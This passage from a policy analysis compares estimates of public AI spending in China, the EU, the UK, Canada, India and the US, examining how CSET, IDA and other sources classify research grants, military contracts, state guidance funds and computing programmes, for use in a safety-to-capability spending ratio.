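The high total is 44 billion yuan above the low one. Applied research and experimental development account for about 26 billion of the difference, defence for about 17 billion, and basic research for just over 1 billion. So the result depends mostly on how many of those 594 sub-projects are really AI.

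Acharya and Arnold used two rules to classify sub-projects from short, often vague descriptions. The strict rule required a description to mention AI, data mining, or an intelligent system or control, or to name an AI method, and 22 sub-projects passed. The generous rule required only that the sub-project or its parent programme use a word such as "smart", "robot" or "autonomous", and 85 passed. The 63 that passed only the generous rule might include AI projects, such as a robot that learns by trial and error, and projects without AI, such as a street lamp with a sensor.

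The strict rule can miss projects that use AI, because the descriptions give a project's goals but not its methods. Searches for "machine learning", "neural network" and other techniques found nothing.

The funding calls also give no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold split each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This put AI's share at 3 per cent under the strict rule and 13 per cent under the generous one. They then lowered the 13 per cent to 10, partly because much of that money was for robotics and smart infrastructure and probably paid for hardware. This is a fair reason for a cut, but the size of the cut is a judgement. Keeping 13 per cent would have added about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), as much as their whole low estimate for applied research and development.

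The dates also do not quite match, because the calls used to estimate 2018 spending ran from October 2018 to August 2019. NSFC's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, and if AI funding in the Key Programmes was also growing, the later calls would overstate AI's share in 2018.

Both ends of the range in the defence row assume that all of the unexplained money was military, which Acharya and Arnold themselves consider highly unlikely, so actual defence spending could be lower than the low figure. If half of the unexplained money was military, the overall range would be about $1.8 billion to $7.0 billion.

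The defence figure still got a lot of attention. MIT Technology Review concluded from the estimate that most Chinese AI money went to civilian work and that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. It later corrected the article to be more cautious about the military figures, which was sensible because the conclusion relied on the least certain row of the table.

Comparisons with the US crosscut need care for another reason. The Chinese totals include provinces and cities, while the crosscut covers only federal agencies.

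A hypothetical Chinese safety programme of $30 million would have been 1.5 per cent of the low total, 0.4 per cent of the high total and 0.04 per cent of $70 billion.

### A narrower count from the Institute for Defense Analyses

Two months after the CSET paper, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses published *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the study for which they had drawn up their comparison criteria. In their 2019 plan, Colvin and colleagues had intended to count anything labelled as AI. The 2020 study instead used NITRD's categories, so that the Chinese figures would be comparable with the American ones, and counted a project only if it would be "core AI" in the US crosscut.

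They found $138 million for 2018, from three sources:

- NSFC provided $32 million. The researchers collected the foundation's published awards in seven programmes, which made up about 70 per cent of its direct research funding, and counted five of its subject codes as AI. These codes received 1.0 per cent of the money.
- The National Key R&D Programmes provided $24 million. A keyword search of 62 programmes found 61 projects. After reading the descriptions, the researchers kept only 11, worth 0.7 per cent of the money.
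- A "megaproject" called New Generation Artificial Intelligence provided $82 million. The science ministry had budgeted 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. The researchers judged 10 of these to be core AI and assumed that every task would get the same amount.

Colvin and colleagues assume that the largest of these amounts, the megaproject's $82 million, covers the whole project rather than 2018 alone. Such projects are meant to last three to five years. Spread evenly over that period, the $82 million becomes $16 million to $27 million a year, and the total falls to between $72 million and $83 million.

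Colvin and colleagues call their $138 million figure a lower bound. It covers only the money they could trace, whereas Acharya and Arnold extended their shares to all public R&D, so it isn't directly comparable with CSET's billions. For the same three sources, Colvin and colleagues put CSET's figures at $211 million to $452 million, about 1.5 to 3.3 times their own.

Most of the disagreement about AI shares concerns the Key Programmes, where Colvin and colleagues found 0.7 per cent and CSET found 3 to 13 per cent. Colvin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to having read each project instead of relying on keywords. But they also placed 33 of the 61 projects in neighbouring categories such as robotics, networks and data management. Adding those 33 projects, worth 610 million yuan, to the 11 core ones raises the share to 3.5 per cent, close to CSET's strict figure. The two teams may therefore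 have seen much the same research but disagreed about how much of it to call AI.

Neither choice quite matches the full US crosscut, which also includes the AI part of neighbouring categories such as robotics. Colvin and colleagues could not add that part for China because they found nothing that shows how much of a robotics project is AI.

If their two shares held for all civilian R&D, China would have spent about $0.5 billion on core AI research in 2018, compared with CSET's low civilian estimate of $1.7 billion. Colvin and colleagues reject that kind of calculation. NSFC and the Key Programmes account for only about 10 per cent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on civilian R&D. Much of the rest is awarded without open competition, such as regular funding for the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leaves far less of a public record.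 Both teams also studied programmes already known to fund AI, which may not be typical.

They conclude that nobody can make a credible national estimate from public data. This is a strong objection to using $2.0 billion or $8.4 billion as a denominator, but a weaker one to CSET's claim that China was not spending tens of billions. If AI's share of the two programmes is higher than average, the true total is lower than CSET's. CSET's claim would be wrong only if AI's share of the unseen 90 per cent were much higher than its share of programmes known to fund it.

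Even NSFC grants, the best-documented part of the Chinese figures, are hard to compare with American spending because they pay for somewhat different things. They can't cover any of a lead researcher's salary, while grants from the US National Science Foundation can cover up to two months of it.

### Military AI

CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* examined purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It used 18,354 public equipment contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. CSET searched the contract names for 14 broad terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 matches. It removed 180 of these by hand because "learning" also matched contracts for military education and "robot" matched ordinary factory machinery. The remaining 343 were 1.9 per cent of the sample.

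They then scaled this up to the PLA's whole equipment budget. The PLA spent 41 per cent of its budget on equipment in 2017, the latest year with data. The same share of its 2021 budget would be about $86 billion, and 1.9 per cent of that is $1.6 billion. CSET's summary of the study presents this as a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and research spending is mostly missing from the data.

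The study also gives a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. The lower figure measures purchases, based on the contracts, while the upper figure is Acharya and Arnold's ceiling for defence AI research in a different year, 2018. Since the PLA pays for both purchases and research, its total could be well above the range.

Actual spending could also be below $1.6 billion if AI contracts are smaller than the average military purchase. The estimate assumes that AI's share of spending equals its 1.9 per cent share of the number of contracts. Only 205 of the 343 AI contracts listed a price, and these averaged $240,000. At that average, all 343 would be worth $82 million, or roughly $120 million over a full year, which is less than a tenth of $1.6 billion.

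The estimate also depends on which buyers are included. Defence companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded about four fifths of the contracts. About one in 20 contracts from the PLA's five service branches, which include the navy and air force, involved AI. Applying that share to the same equipment budget would give $4.3 billion.

CSET concluded that the PLA spent about as much on AI as the US military, and The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported the same. The South China Morning Post said China could be spending as much as the United States "or even more". The result depends on the choice of American figure. CSET cites estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for US military AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Autonomous vehicles make up 35 per cent of the contracts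 in the Chinese count, so the fairer American figure is the sum of the two, or $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. By that measure, the United States probably spent more.

More recent work uses larger samples but does not establish how much was spent. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) describes findings from 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. That is about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. Purchases may well have grown, but a wider search or fuller records would also raise the count. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) covers thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests are good evidence of what the armed forces want, but they come before any money is spent.

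### Figures for 2023 to 2025

Several newer figures describe Chinese public money for AI or for science, but none of them replaces the 2018 estimate.

The official budgets are the most reliable figures. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, puts the 2023 budgets of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and NSFC at 170 billion and 42.8 billion yuan, and describes both as money for basic research. But the academy's budget alone is more than two and a half times what the finance ministry reported for all basic research in 2018, so it probably also covers applied work and running costs. Neither budget separates out AI. NSFC's projects for 2023 did include a programme on explainable AI methods, some of which might count as safety research in a safety-to-capability ratio.

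The government budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. CSET's 2018 estimate ranged from 1.6 to 6.9 per cent of the ministry's science and technology total. The same percentages of the 2025 budget would give about $3 billion to $12 billion, but this assumes that AI's share of research has not changed since before ChatGPT, which is very unlikely.

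The AI share matters more now because the budgets are larger. Caixin Global (2025) puts the government's contribution at around 18 per cent of all Chinese R&D in 2022. Luong gives the national total as 3 trillion yuan, so the government's part was about 540 billion yuan. An error of five percentage points in AI's share would change the estimate of public AI spending by almost $4 billion. A proper update would require a new count of AI projects in recent grants and funding calls.

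Other recent statements cover more than research. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future judged that China's government-led funding for AI-related technologies probably exceeds funding from US federal and state governments combined. That may be right, but the comparison gives no total for Chinese research, and "government-led" funding can include money from investors who follow the state's lead.

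The largest new estimate comes from Bank of America, which forecast that capital spending on AI in China would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in 2025, as Fintech News Hong Kong reported. Up to 400 billion yuan of that ($56 billion, according to Tech Wire Asia) would come from government. Capital spending covers things like buildings and equipment, and most of it would not count as R&D. The government part would equal almost a third of China's 2025 science and technology budget, so much of it probably comes from outside that budget.

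Asia Business Outlook has treated this forecast the way commentators treated Jamieson's, calling the $56 billion a "massive jump" from the few billion of earlier years. Those few billion are probably the CSET estimate, in which case most of the jump comes from comparing spending on research with spending on construction. A $30 million safety programme would be 0.05 per cent of the bank's $56 billion, almost the same as its share of the $70 billion from 2018.

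## Chinese state guidance funds

Estimates of China's public spending on AI research leave out the stakes that guidance funds buy in companies. Some of the largest figures quoted for Chinese AI spending, including $184 billion and $912 billion, are based on these funds. To decide whether either figure belongs in the denominator of a safety-to-capability ratio, it helps to know where the funds get their money, how much of it they invest, and how much of that goes to AI.

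### How a fund raises and invests money

The first guidance fund probably dates from 2002, and governments across China created many more from about 2014. Colvin and colleagues describe the usual process:

1. A ministry, province or city announces a fund, with a target size, an industry to support and a sum that it will contribute itself.
2. An investment firm raises money from other investors and applies to manage the fund, or the government appoints a manager.
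3. The government adds its own contribution.
4. The fund buys stakes in companies, or puts its money into other funds that do so.

Beraja and colleagues studied 1,863 Chinese state guidance funds and found that 73 per cent of the amount invested went first into other funds, many of which then invested in further funds.

The government's contribution comes from taxes and land sales. The rest often comes from state-owned firms and state banks, although Chinese officials call it "social capital", which sounds private. Sources disagree about the proportions. Acharya and Arnold describe a typical fund in which the government pledges a small amount and asks others for much more, while Beraja and colleagues write that the government usually supplies the majority. Colvin and colleagues put the central government's share of centrally run funds at anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, so such a fund of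 10 billion yuan could contain between 2 billion and 10 billion yuan of central government money.

The OECD's R&D rules exclude money that state firms raise for themselves, and this matters more now that private investors have pulled back. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. A count of budget money alone would leave out much of this capital.

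### Targets and commitments

Governments announce how much a fund aims to raise long before it has the money. By 2022, Chinese officials had reportedly set up 2,107 guidance funds with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, but the funds had raised about $940 billion from public and private sources, according to CSET. Acharya and Arnold give similar figures for 2018, as does Wang for 2024.

| Date | Combined target ($ billion) | Raised or committed ($ billion) | Share of target |
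|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | More than 1,700 | 584 | About a third |
| 2022 | 1,860 | 940 | 51% |
| End of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | 1,440 | 895 | 62% |

The last row leaves out a group of infrastructure funds that the earlier rows may include, so the rising share does not necessarily mean the funds got better at raising money.

Some of the targets were never realistic. One fund in Hubei province aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's economic output in 2016. Shanghai's AI fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target.

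Even the middle column overstates the cash available. Wang explains that the 2024 figure counts what investors have committed, not what they have paid in. Zero2IPO, a Chinese data company, supplied both that figure and the $940 billion for 2022, which may have the same limitation. Funds also don't always invest the cash they have. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) notes that many have failed to invest as planned.

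### How $912 billion became a figure for AI

The $912 billion comes from Beraja and colleagues and covers every industry the funds invest in, from chips to business services. Their figure for AI is $184 billion, invested in 9,623 firms between 2000 and 2023.

The mistaken idea that Chinese government funds put $912 billion into AI probably started with a summary of a research paper. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, opens by reporting that government funds channelled $912 billion "into strategic industries like AI". Further down, it explains that AI firms received 23 per cent of the money, or about $210 billion. Anyone who quotes only the opening could easily present the whole sum as AI spending, which is more than four times what AI firms received.

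The brief also wrongly describes the 23 per cent as going to 1.4 million AI-related firms. China's business register lists 1.4 million AI firms in total, and the funds invested in fewer than 1 per cent of them.

Other sources report the two amounts separately. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, gives $912 billion for several sectors and $184 billion for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives both figures too, but it dates the $912 billion to 2000 to 2023, while Beraja and colleagues attribute it to the decade ending in mid-2023. This averages $39 billion a year over the longer period and $91 billion a year over the shorter one.

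It is unclear whether the funds invested $912 billion. Beraja and colleagues describe that figure as money invested in their introduction, but as the funds' total capital in their description of the data, which would include money not yet invested. Their percentages don't resolve the discrepancy. If $184 billion is 23 per cent of the money invested, the total invested is about $800 billion. The funds could have invested 88 per cent of their capital, but that would be surprising given how often they struggle to invest it. Or the $800 billion could be the part the researchers traced to companies, but they put that part at more than 90 per cent.

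### How the researchers identified AI investments

The guidance funds put so much of their money through other funds that a list of their direct investments would miss most of the companies they support. Beraja and colleagues used shareholder records to trace the money through up to four layers of ownership, stopping whenever they reached a company that makes goods or provides services.

This tracing identifies the companies, but the paper's account of it doesn't explain how the researchers divided each investment between the guidance fund and other investors. Suppose a city's guidance fund contributes 100 million yuan of a venture fund's 400 million, and the venture fund then invests 40 million in a robotics company. The guidance fund's share of that investment is 10 million, so counting the full 40 million would overstate it fourfold. The account also doesn't separate budget money from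 other investors' money in the guidance fund itself, so the $184 billion is not purely government spending even if the researchers divided every investment correctly.

The researchers identified AI firms by searching business descriptions in the company register for 13 terms. These range from specific terms, such as "deep learning" and "computer vision", to much broader ones, such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". A company that installs motors on factory conveyor belts could qualify by describing its business as automation, and the whole investment in it would then count as AI.

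Other lists of Chinese AI companies are far shorter than the 9,623 that the guidance funds invested in. ITIF counted 1,944 in mainland China, about a fifth as many, using the commercial database Crunchbase. Beijing had around 2,400 AI-related companies in March 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the national total, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. That implies about 6,000 nationwide. The dates differ, and many firms have closed, but neither seems enough to explain gaps this large.

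It is hard to calculate how much a narrower definition would reduce the $184 billion, but two estimates of AI's share of venture investment give a rough idea. Beraja and colleagues applied the same test to private venture funds and found that 21 per cent of their investment went to AI firms. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) puts AI at 11.7 per cent of all venture investment in China in 2023. If a definition like PitchBook's reduced the government funds' AI investment in the same proportion, the $184 billion would fall to about $100 billion. The two estimates cover different periods, so this only indicates how much the search terms might matter.

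### CSET's estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold approached the question from the other end. They had no records of individual investments, so they started with the funds' targets and reduced the total step by step:

1. They picked out 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other advanced technology. The combined target was $628 billion.
2. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised at most a third of their targets, so they assumed that these 48 had raised no more than $209 billion.
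3. They assumed that the funds invested a fifth of this each year, or about $40 billion. The rate came from China's national chip fund, which invests unusually fast.
4. They assumed that 5 to 20 per cent of the investment went to AI, about twice the share they had found in public research programmes. This gave $2 billion to $8 billion.

They chose generous assumptions and suspected that the true amount was lower. Many guidance funds are meant to take up to ten years to invest their capital. If the funds invested a tenth of their capital each year instead of a fifth, the estimate would be $1 billion to $4 billion.

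CSET's estimate covers a single year, while the $184 billion covers 2000 to mid-2023. That is an average of $7.8 billion a year, just inside CSET's range.

That agreement is misleading, because the funds invested little in AI in the early years. Beraja and colleagues found steady growth from 2015 onwards. If nearly all of the $184 billion was invested in the decade ending in mid-2023, the average is about $18 billion a year, more than twice CSET's highest figure.

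Part of the remaining gap comes from the number of funds. CSET's 48 funds invest $40 billion a year, while the much larger set in the other study invests about $80 billion. The rest comes from AI's share of that investment, which is 5 to 20 per cent in CSET's estimate and 23 per cent in the other study's. At 23 per cent, CSET's estimate would be about $9 billion, and doubling the investment would bring that to $18 billion.

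Colvin and colleagues estimated that all venture investment in Chinese AI companies came to about $6 billion in 2018 and reasoned that guidance funds could not have invested more than that. This would rule out the top of CSET's range, but only if the commercial databases behind the $6 billion include the guidance funds' investments. Stanford HAI warns that the database it uses for private investment does not account for government-backed funding in countries like China.

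The databases also differ. ITIF puts all investment in Chinese AI companies at $86 billion for 2014 to 2024, while OECD data in Haag's note put venture investment alone at $276 billion for 2012 to 2024. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. A ceiling based on the OECD data would be much higher.

| Estimate of yearly AI investment | Amount ($ billion) | A $30 million safety programme as a share |
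|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold, 2018 | 2–8 | 0.4–1.5% |
| Colvin and colleagues, ceiling for 2018 | 6 | 0.5% |
| Beraja and colleagues, averaged over 2000 to mid-2023 | 7.8 | 0.4% |
| Beraja and colleagues, all assigned to the last decade | 18 | 0.2% |
| The $912 billion mistaken for AI, over a decade | 91 | 0.03% |

Every row includes money from non-government investors. If the government supplied a fifth of the money in a row, the lowest share Colvin and colleagues give for central funds, then less than $4 billion of an $18 billion investment would come from public budgets.

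### Whether equity counts as public AI spending

Acharya and Arnold leave the funds out of their total for AI research because a company can spend money from a share sale on anything, including offices and advertising. Colvin and colleagues add that even the part spent on research need not be for AI. In their comparison with US federal research, guidance funds failed at least three of their four criteria for a comparable expenditure.

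Acharya and Arnold would instead compare the funds with private investment in AI companies. A fair comparison would then have to include American venture capital, and they expected the result to favour the United States.

Stanford HAI reports that Chinese AI companies raised $12.4 billion from private investors in 2025, while American ones raised 23 times as much. It cites the guidance funds as a reason to think these figures understate the capital going into Chinese AI.

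Counting the funds would surely lower the ratio, but the $184 billion was invested over many years and can't be added to one year of private investment. Adding a yearly average of $7.8 billion to the Chinese figure would reduce the ratio to about 14 to 1, and adding $18 billion would reduce it to about 9 to 1. Both calculations assume that the funds invested at their past average rate in 2025.

They may also count some money twice. Of the 9,623 AI firms that received government money, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and these firms account for 52 per cent of the government funds' portfolio. CSET notes that Crunchbase gives the total raised in a funding round but not each investor's contribution. A private investment figure drawn from such a database can already include a guidance fund's money.

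Including the funds in a broad measure of state support can also be justified. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. The state now relies more on investment funds and on directing credit to favoured industries. A denominator that includes only grants and purchases could therefore show Chinese support for AI falling when the government had only changed how it provides the money.

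DiPippo and colleagues also point out that this shift moves costs from the public budget to firms and other institutions. If a state bank invests in an AI fund under political pressure, the government has directed the money without spending it. An estimate that includes that investment better reflects the government's influence over AI but overstates what it spent.

The funds do not belong in the denominator of a ratio that compares safety research with AI research. They could be included in a ratio that covers all state support for AI, if the denominator counts only the government's share of each investment and the numerator counts any stakes in companies that do safety testing.

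### What the stakes cost in the end

A guidance fund can sell the stakes it buys, so the government may get its money back, unlike with a grant. The estimates of guidance fund investment are all gross. If a fund buys shares for 100 million yuan and later sells them for 120 million, the estimates include the 100 million and don't subtract the proceeds of the sale. If the fund then invests those proceeds in another company, a running total includes that purchase too, even though the government has contributed no new money.

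Guidance funds are less likely than ordinary investors to make a profit. To attract other investors, the government often accepts a cap on its return, and they share the rest of the profit. The government still loses its money if the companies fail. Suppose an investor buys two stakes for 100 million yuan each. One company fails and the other triples in value. An ordinary investor would get back 300 million, a gain of 100 million. A government with its return capped at 5 per cent would get back 105 million, a loss of 95 million.

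Other terms protect investors. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for going public. Wang reports that the founder is also personally liable in about two thirds of these deals. These terms make the investment more like a loan, but a company that has missed its targets is often short of cash, so the investor may recover little.

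Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms increased their software output by around 500 per cent after government funds invested in them. Output grew more slowly at firms with private backing, but those firms had about three times as much software at the time of investment. The researchers counted software products rather than earnings, so the finding doesn't establish that the investments were profitable. DiPippo and colleagues describe serious weaknesses in the local funds, including corruption, short-term thinking and rules that restrict where they can invest.

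The net cost could therefore be far below the gross amount. If investors eventually recover 90 per cent of the $184 billion, the loss is about $18 billion, or $1.8 billion a year over a decade. If they recover half, the loss is $9.2 billion a year. These recovery rates are illustrative. The government's share of the losses would depend on how much of the money was its own.

### New funds and stakes since 2025

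In March 2025 Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's economic planning agency, announced a national venture capital fund for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The fund was expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years, Gan and Liu reported in *China announces high-tech fund to grow AI, emerging industries*. The money would come from local governments and private firms, according to Nover in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*.

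Later descriptions omit some of these conditions. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists a "$138 billion state VC fund", and Haag describes the sum as dedicated to AI and quantum technology. Neither mentions that most of the money would come from other investors.

The fund started with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), a tenth of the headline figure. Spread over 20 years, that is $0.7 billion a year. The fund covers several industries. If AI firms received 23 per cent of the money, as they did from earlier funds, they would get about $160 million a year. A $30 million safety programme would be 0.02 per cent of the headline figure and 19 per cent of the $160 million. AI firms will probably get more than $160 million a year in the early years, since venture funds tend to buy stakes first and sell them later.

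The national fund passes its money to three regional funds, which finance smaller funds that private investment firms usually run. Wang puts the regional funds at 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each. Part of that capital comes from the national fund, so adding the regional totals to its 100 billion yuan would count that part twice. By the time of Wang's account, the regional funds had signed more than 25 deals in AI and other fields such as chips and drug development.

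In January 2025, China also created a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund specifically for AI. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) describes it as a joint venture between the national chip fund and a state-backed investment company, so adding the two funds together would again count some money twice. The city of Beijing also plans a 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics over 15 years, and Shenzhen plans one of 10 billion yuan.

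Some of the best-known Chinese AI companies have state investors or may soon have them. In June 2026 the new AI fund was reportedly finalising talks to join the first outside funding round of DeepSeek, which develops some of China's leading AI models, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026). The robot maker Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from a group that included two state-backed investors and the private company Meituan. Without a breakdown by investor, an analyst adding that round to a total for public spending would have to guess how much of the money was public.

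Counts of such deals depend on definitions as much as the money totals do. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that state-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from about ten a year before 2018. Beraja and colleagues counted more than 20,000 government investments in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or over 800 a year. Only a fifth of these were direct, but those alone would average more than 170 a year.

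The United States may soon face the same accounting problem. The Wire China reported that the Trump administration was discussing possible stakes in OpenAI and other large AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) considers such stakes partly as a way to share the wealth that AI creates. If a company gave the government shares worth $10 billion, the government would have spent nothing. Some of China's stakes serve a purpose similar to regulation, since the state holds a few "golden shares" in a private firm to influence it. A comparison of the two countries' spending should therefore use the price each government paid for its shares, not their current value.

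## Computing centres and chip subsidies

Governments also pay for the machines that train and run AI models, and for factories that make the chips inside them. Most of the evidence on this spending comes from laws, budgets and announcements, and the largest figures usually include companies' planned spending as well as government money.

Governments sometimes announce projects they don't pay for. In January 2025 President Trump presented Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. OpenAI and its partners, not the US government, were to raise the money. One partner, MGX, is an investment company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, so some of the $500 billion may be public money from abroad.

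### How €30 billion becomes €1 billion

The European Union plans seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026).

Two thirds of the funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is private. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) lists up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and another €20 billion from investors. National governments have to match the EU's contribution, so the EU's share is up to €5 billion.

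Most of the €5 billion doesn't exist yet. The buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries acquire supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026) allows for seven projects in two sizes and two phases:

| EU contribution (€ million) | Four medium projects | Three large projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
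| Phase 1, current EU budget | 4 × 100 | 3 × 200 | 1,000 |
| Phase 2, next EU budget | 4 × 400 | 3 × 800 | 4,000 |

Only the first row is a firm offer. The second depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) likewise treats about €1 billion as the only secured part of the EU's share.

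The €30 billion figure probably comes from a legal limit. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) limits the EU's contribution to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. To draw the full €5 billion, the seven projects would have to spend about €29.4 billion (€5 billion ÷ 0.17) on equipment. The consortium that builds each centre also has to pay for the building, the site and the running costs. If the €30 billion was calculated this way, the projects will cost more than that in total, and private money will cover the excess.

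### When the gigafactory money moves

No government can have paid a gigafactory for its services yet, because EuroHPC JU has not chosen any. The call's original deadline was 12 November 2026. An update to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium projects to February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. Some of the national money that should match the EU's €1 billion was therefore still not firm in November. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported an extension to 30 December, presumably for the large projects.

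The EU will buy computing time instead of paying for construction. Payments begin when a centre is ready to operate, up to 18 months after the contract is signed, and continue for five years. If EuroHPC JU signs contracts in mid-2027, payments could start as late as the end of 2028 and run to the end of 2033. Phase 1 would then cost the EU about €200 million a year, or €400 million including matching national funds.

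The EU records the commitment much earlier. A budget table on EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation, lists commitments to EuroHPC JU of €115 million for 2025, €586 million for 2026 and €190 million for 2027. A safety-to-capability ratio based on commitments would therefore dip in 2026, while the gigafactories would not affect a ratio based on outlays until they open.

Two provisions in the regulation could lead an analyst to count money twice. Countries may pay their "national" share from the EU's own recovery fund, so adding that share to total EU spending could count the same euros twice. If an existing AI factory (a smaller, publicly funded centre) expands into a gigafactory, the support it has already received counts towards the EU's 17 per cent.

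### What the auditors found at the AI factories

The smaller centres are further along. EuroHPC JU oversees 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The EU and participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to the factories and antennas, according to *EU expands network of AI Factories, strengthening its AI Continent ambition* (EU Transition Pathways).

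The European Court of Auditors examined EuroHPC JU's accounts for 2024 and reported that the joint undertaking selected the first seven AI factories that December, awarding them about €765 million of EU money. To free up funds, the joint undertaking cancelled or postponed other planned investments. Some of the spending on AI factories is therefore redirected supercomputing money, which raises the AI total without raising the science budget.

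By the end of 2024 the EU had contributed €915 million to EuroHPC JU under the current budget, 29 per cent of its target. Participating countries had contributed €140 million, or 5 per cent, although this leaves out what they paid directly to contractors. These figures cover everything EuroHPC JU does, not only AI.

Even the €915 million is not all spending on machines. EuroHPC JU ended the year with €905 million in unspent cash, built up over several years. It also estimated that up to €88 million could be at risk because it had paid advances to a supplier whose finances were in doubt. For the first seven factories, an analyst could reasonably count €765 million as an obligation, but not as an outlay for 2024.

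### Four other computing programmes

Adding up announcements can give a misleading total for government spending, as the United Kingdom shows. In 2023 the government set aside £300 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI. It also promised another £500 million for the resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. A new government shelved both promises in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had never budgeted for them. In June 2025 it again promised money for Edinburgh, this time up to £750 million, and announced about £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

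The five sums total £3.35 billion, but that includes the shelved £1.3 billion. The firmest evidence of actual spending is Isambard-AI in Bristol, a £225 million machine that opened fully in July 2025.

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. Up to C$700 million of it was meant to help companies and universities build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help firms buy computing time. The 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, of which C$800 million came from money already set aside. Only about C$126 million was new, so adding the two budgets together overstates the total by C$800 million. The reuse also suggests that a large part of the first promise was still unspent a year and a half later.

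India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, including 45.6 billion for computing. Private firms own the processors, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of eligible users' computing charges. For the first financial year, the government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the whole mission, then cut its estimate to 1.7 billion, less than 2 per cent of the five-year budget.

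In the United States, a federal task force recommended in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computers and data. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 with help from other agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which donated computing time and services. The foundation requested $30 million for the pilot for fiscal 2025. Congress never appropriated the $2.6 billion, so it does not belong in any total of spending.

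| Programme | Largest figure | Public part | Period | Best evidence of money moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion | Up to €10 billion, with €1 billion of EU money firm | To about 2033 | No payment before a centre opens |
| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion | All | From 2024 | €765 million of EU awards by the end of 2024 |
| United Kingdom | £3.35 billion | All, but £1.3 billion shelved | 2023–2030 | One £225 million machine in full use |
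| Canada | C$2 billion | All | Five years from 2024 | C$800 million apparently reassigned in 2025 |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees | All | Five years from 2024 | 1.7 billion rupees expected in the first year |
| US research resource | $2.6 billion | All, but only recommended | Six years | $30 million requested for fiscal 2025 |

The American crosscut already includes other federal supercomputing for AI research, but not the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure.

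Canada and India also budgeted for safety in the same packages, so a ratio can be calculated directly. Canada's 2024 budget included C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, in a package of C$2.4 billion. That is 2.1 per cent of the package, or about 12 per cent if computing is left out. India gave its "Safe and Trusted AI" programme 205 million rupees, which is 0.20 per cent of the whole mission and 0.35 per cent of everything except computing. These are promises rather than actual spending, but each country's two figures come from the same announcement and cover almost the same years, which avoids the mismatches in most other comparisons.

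### Public, private and half-public machines

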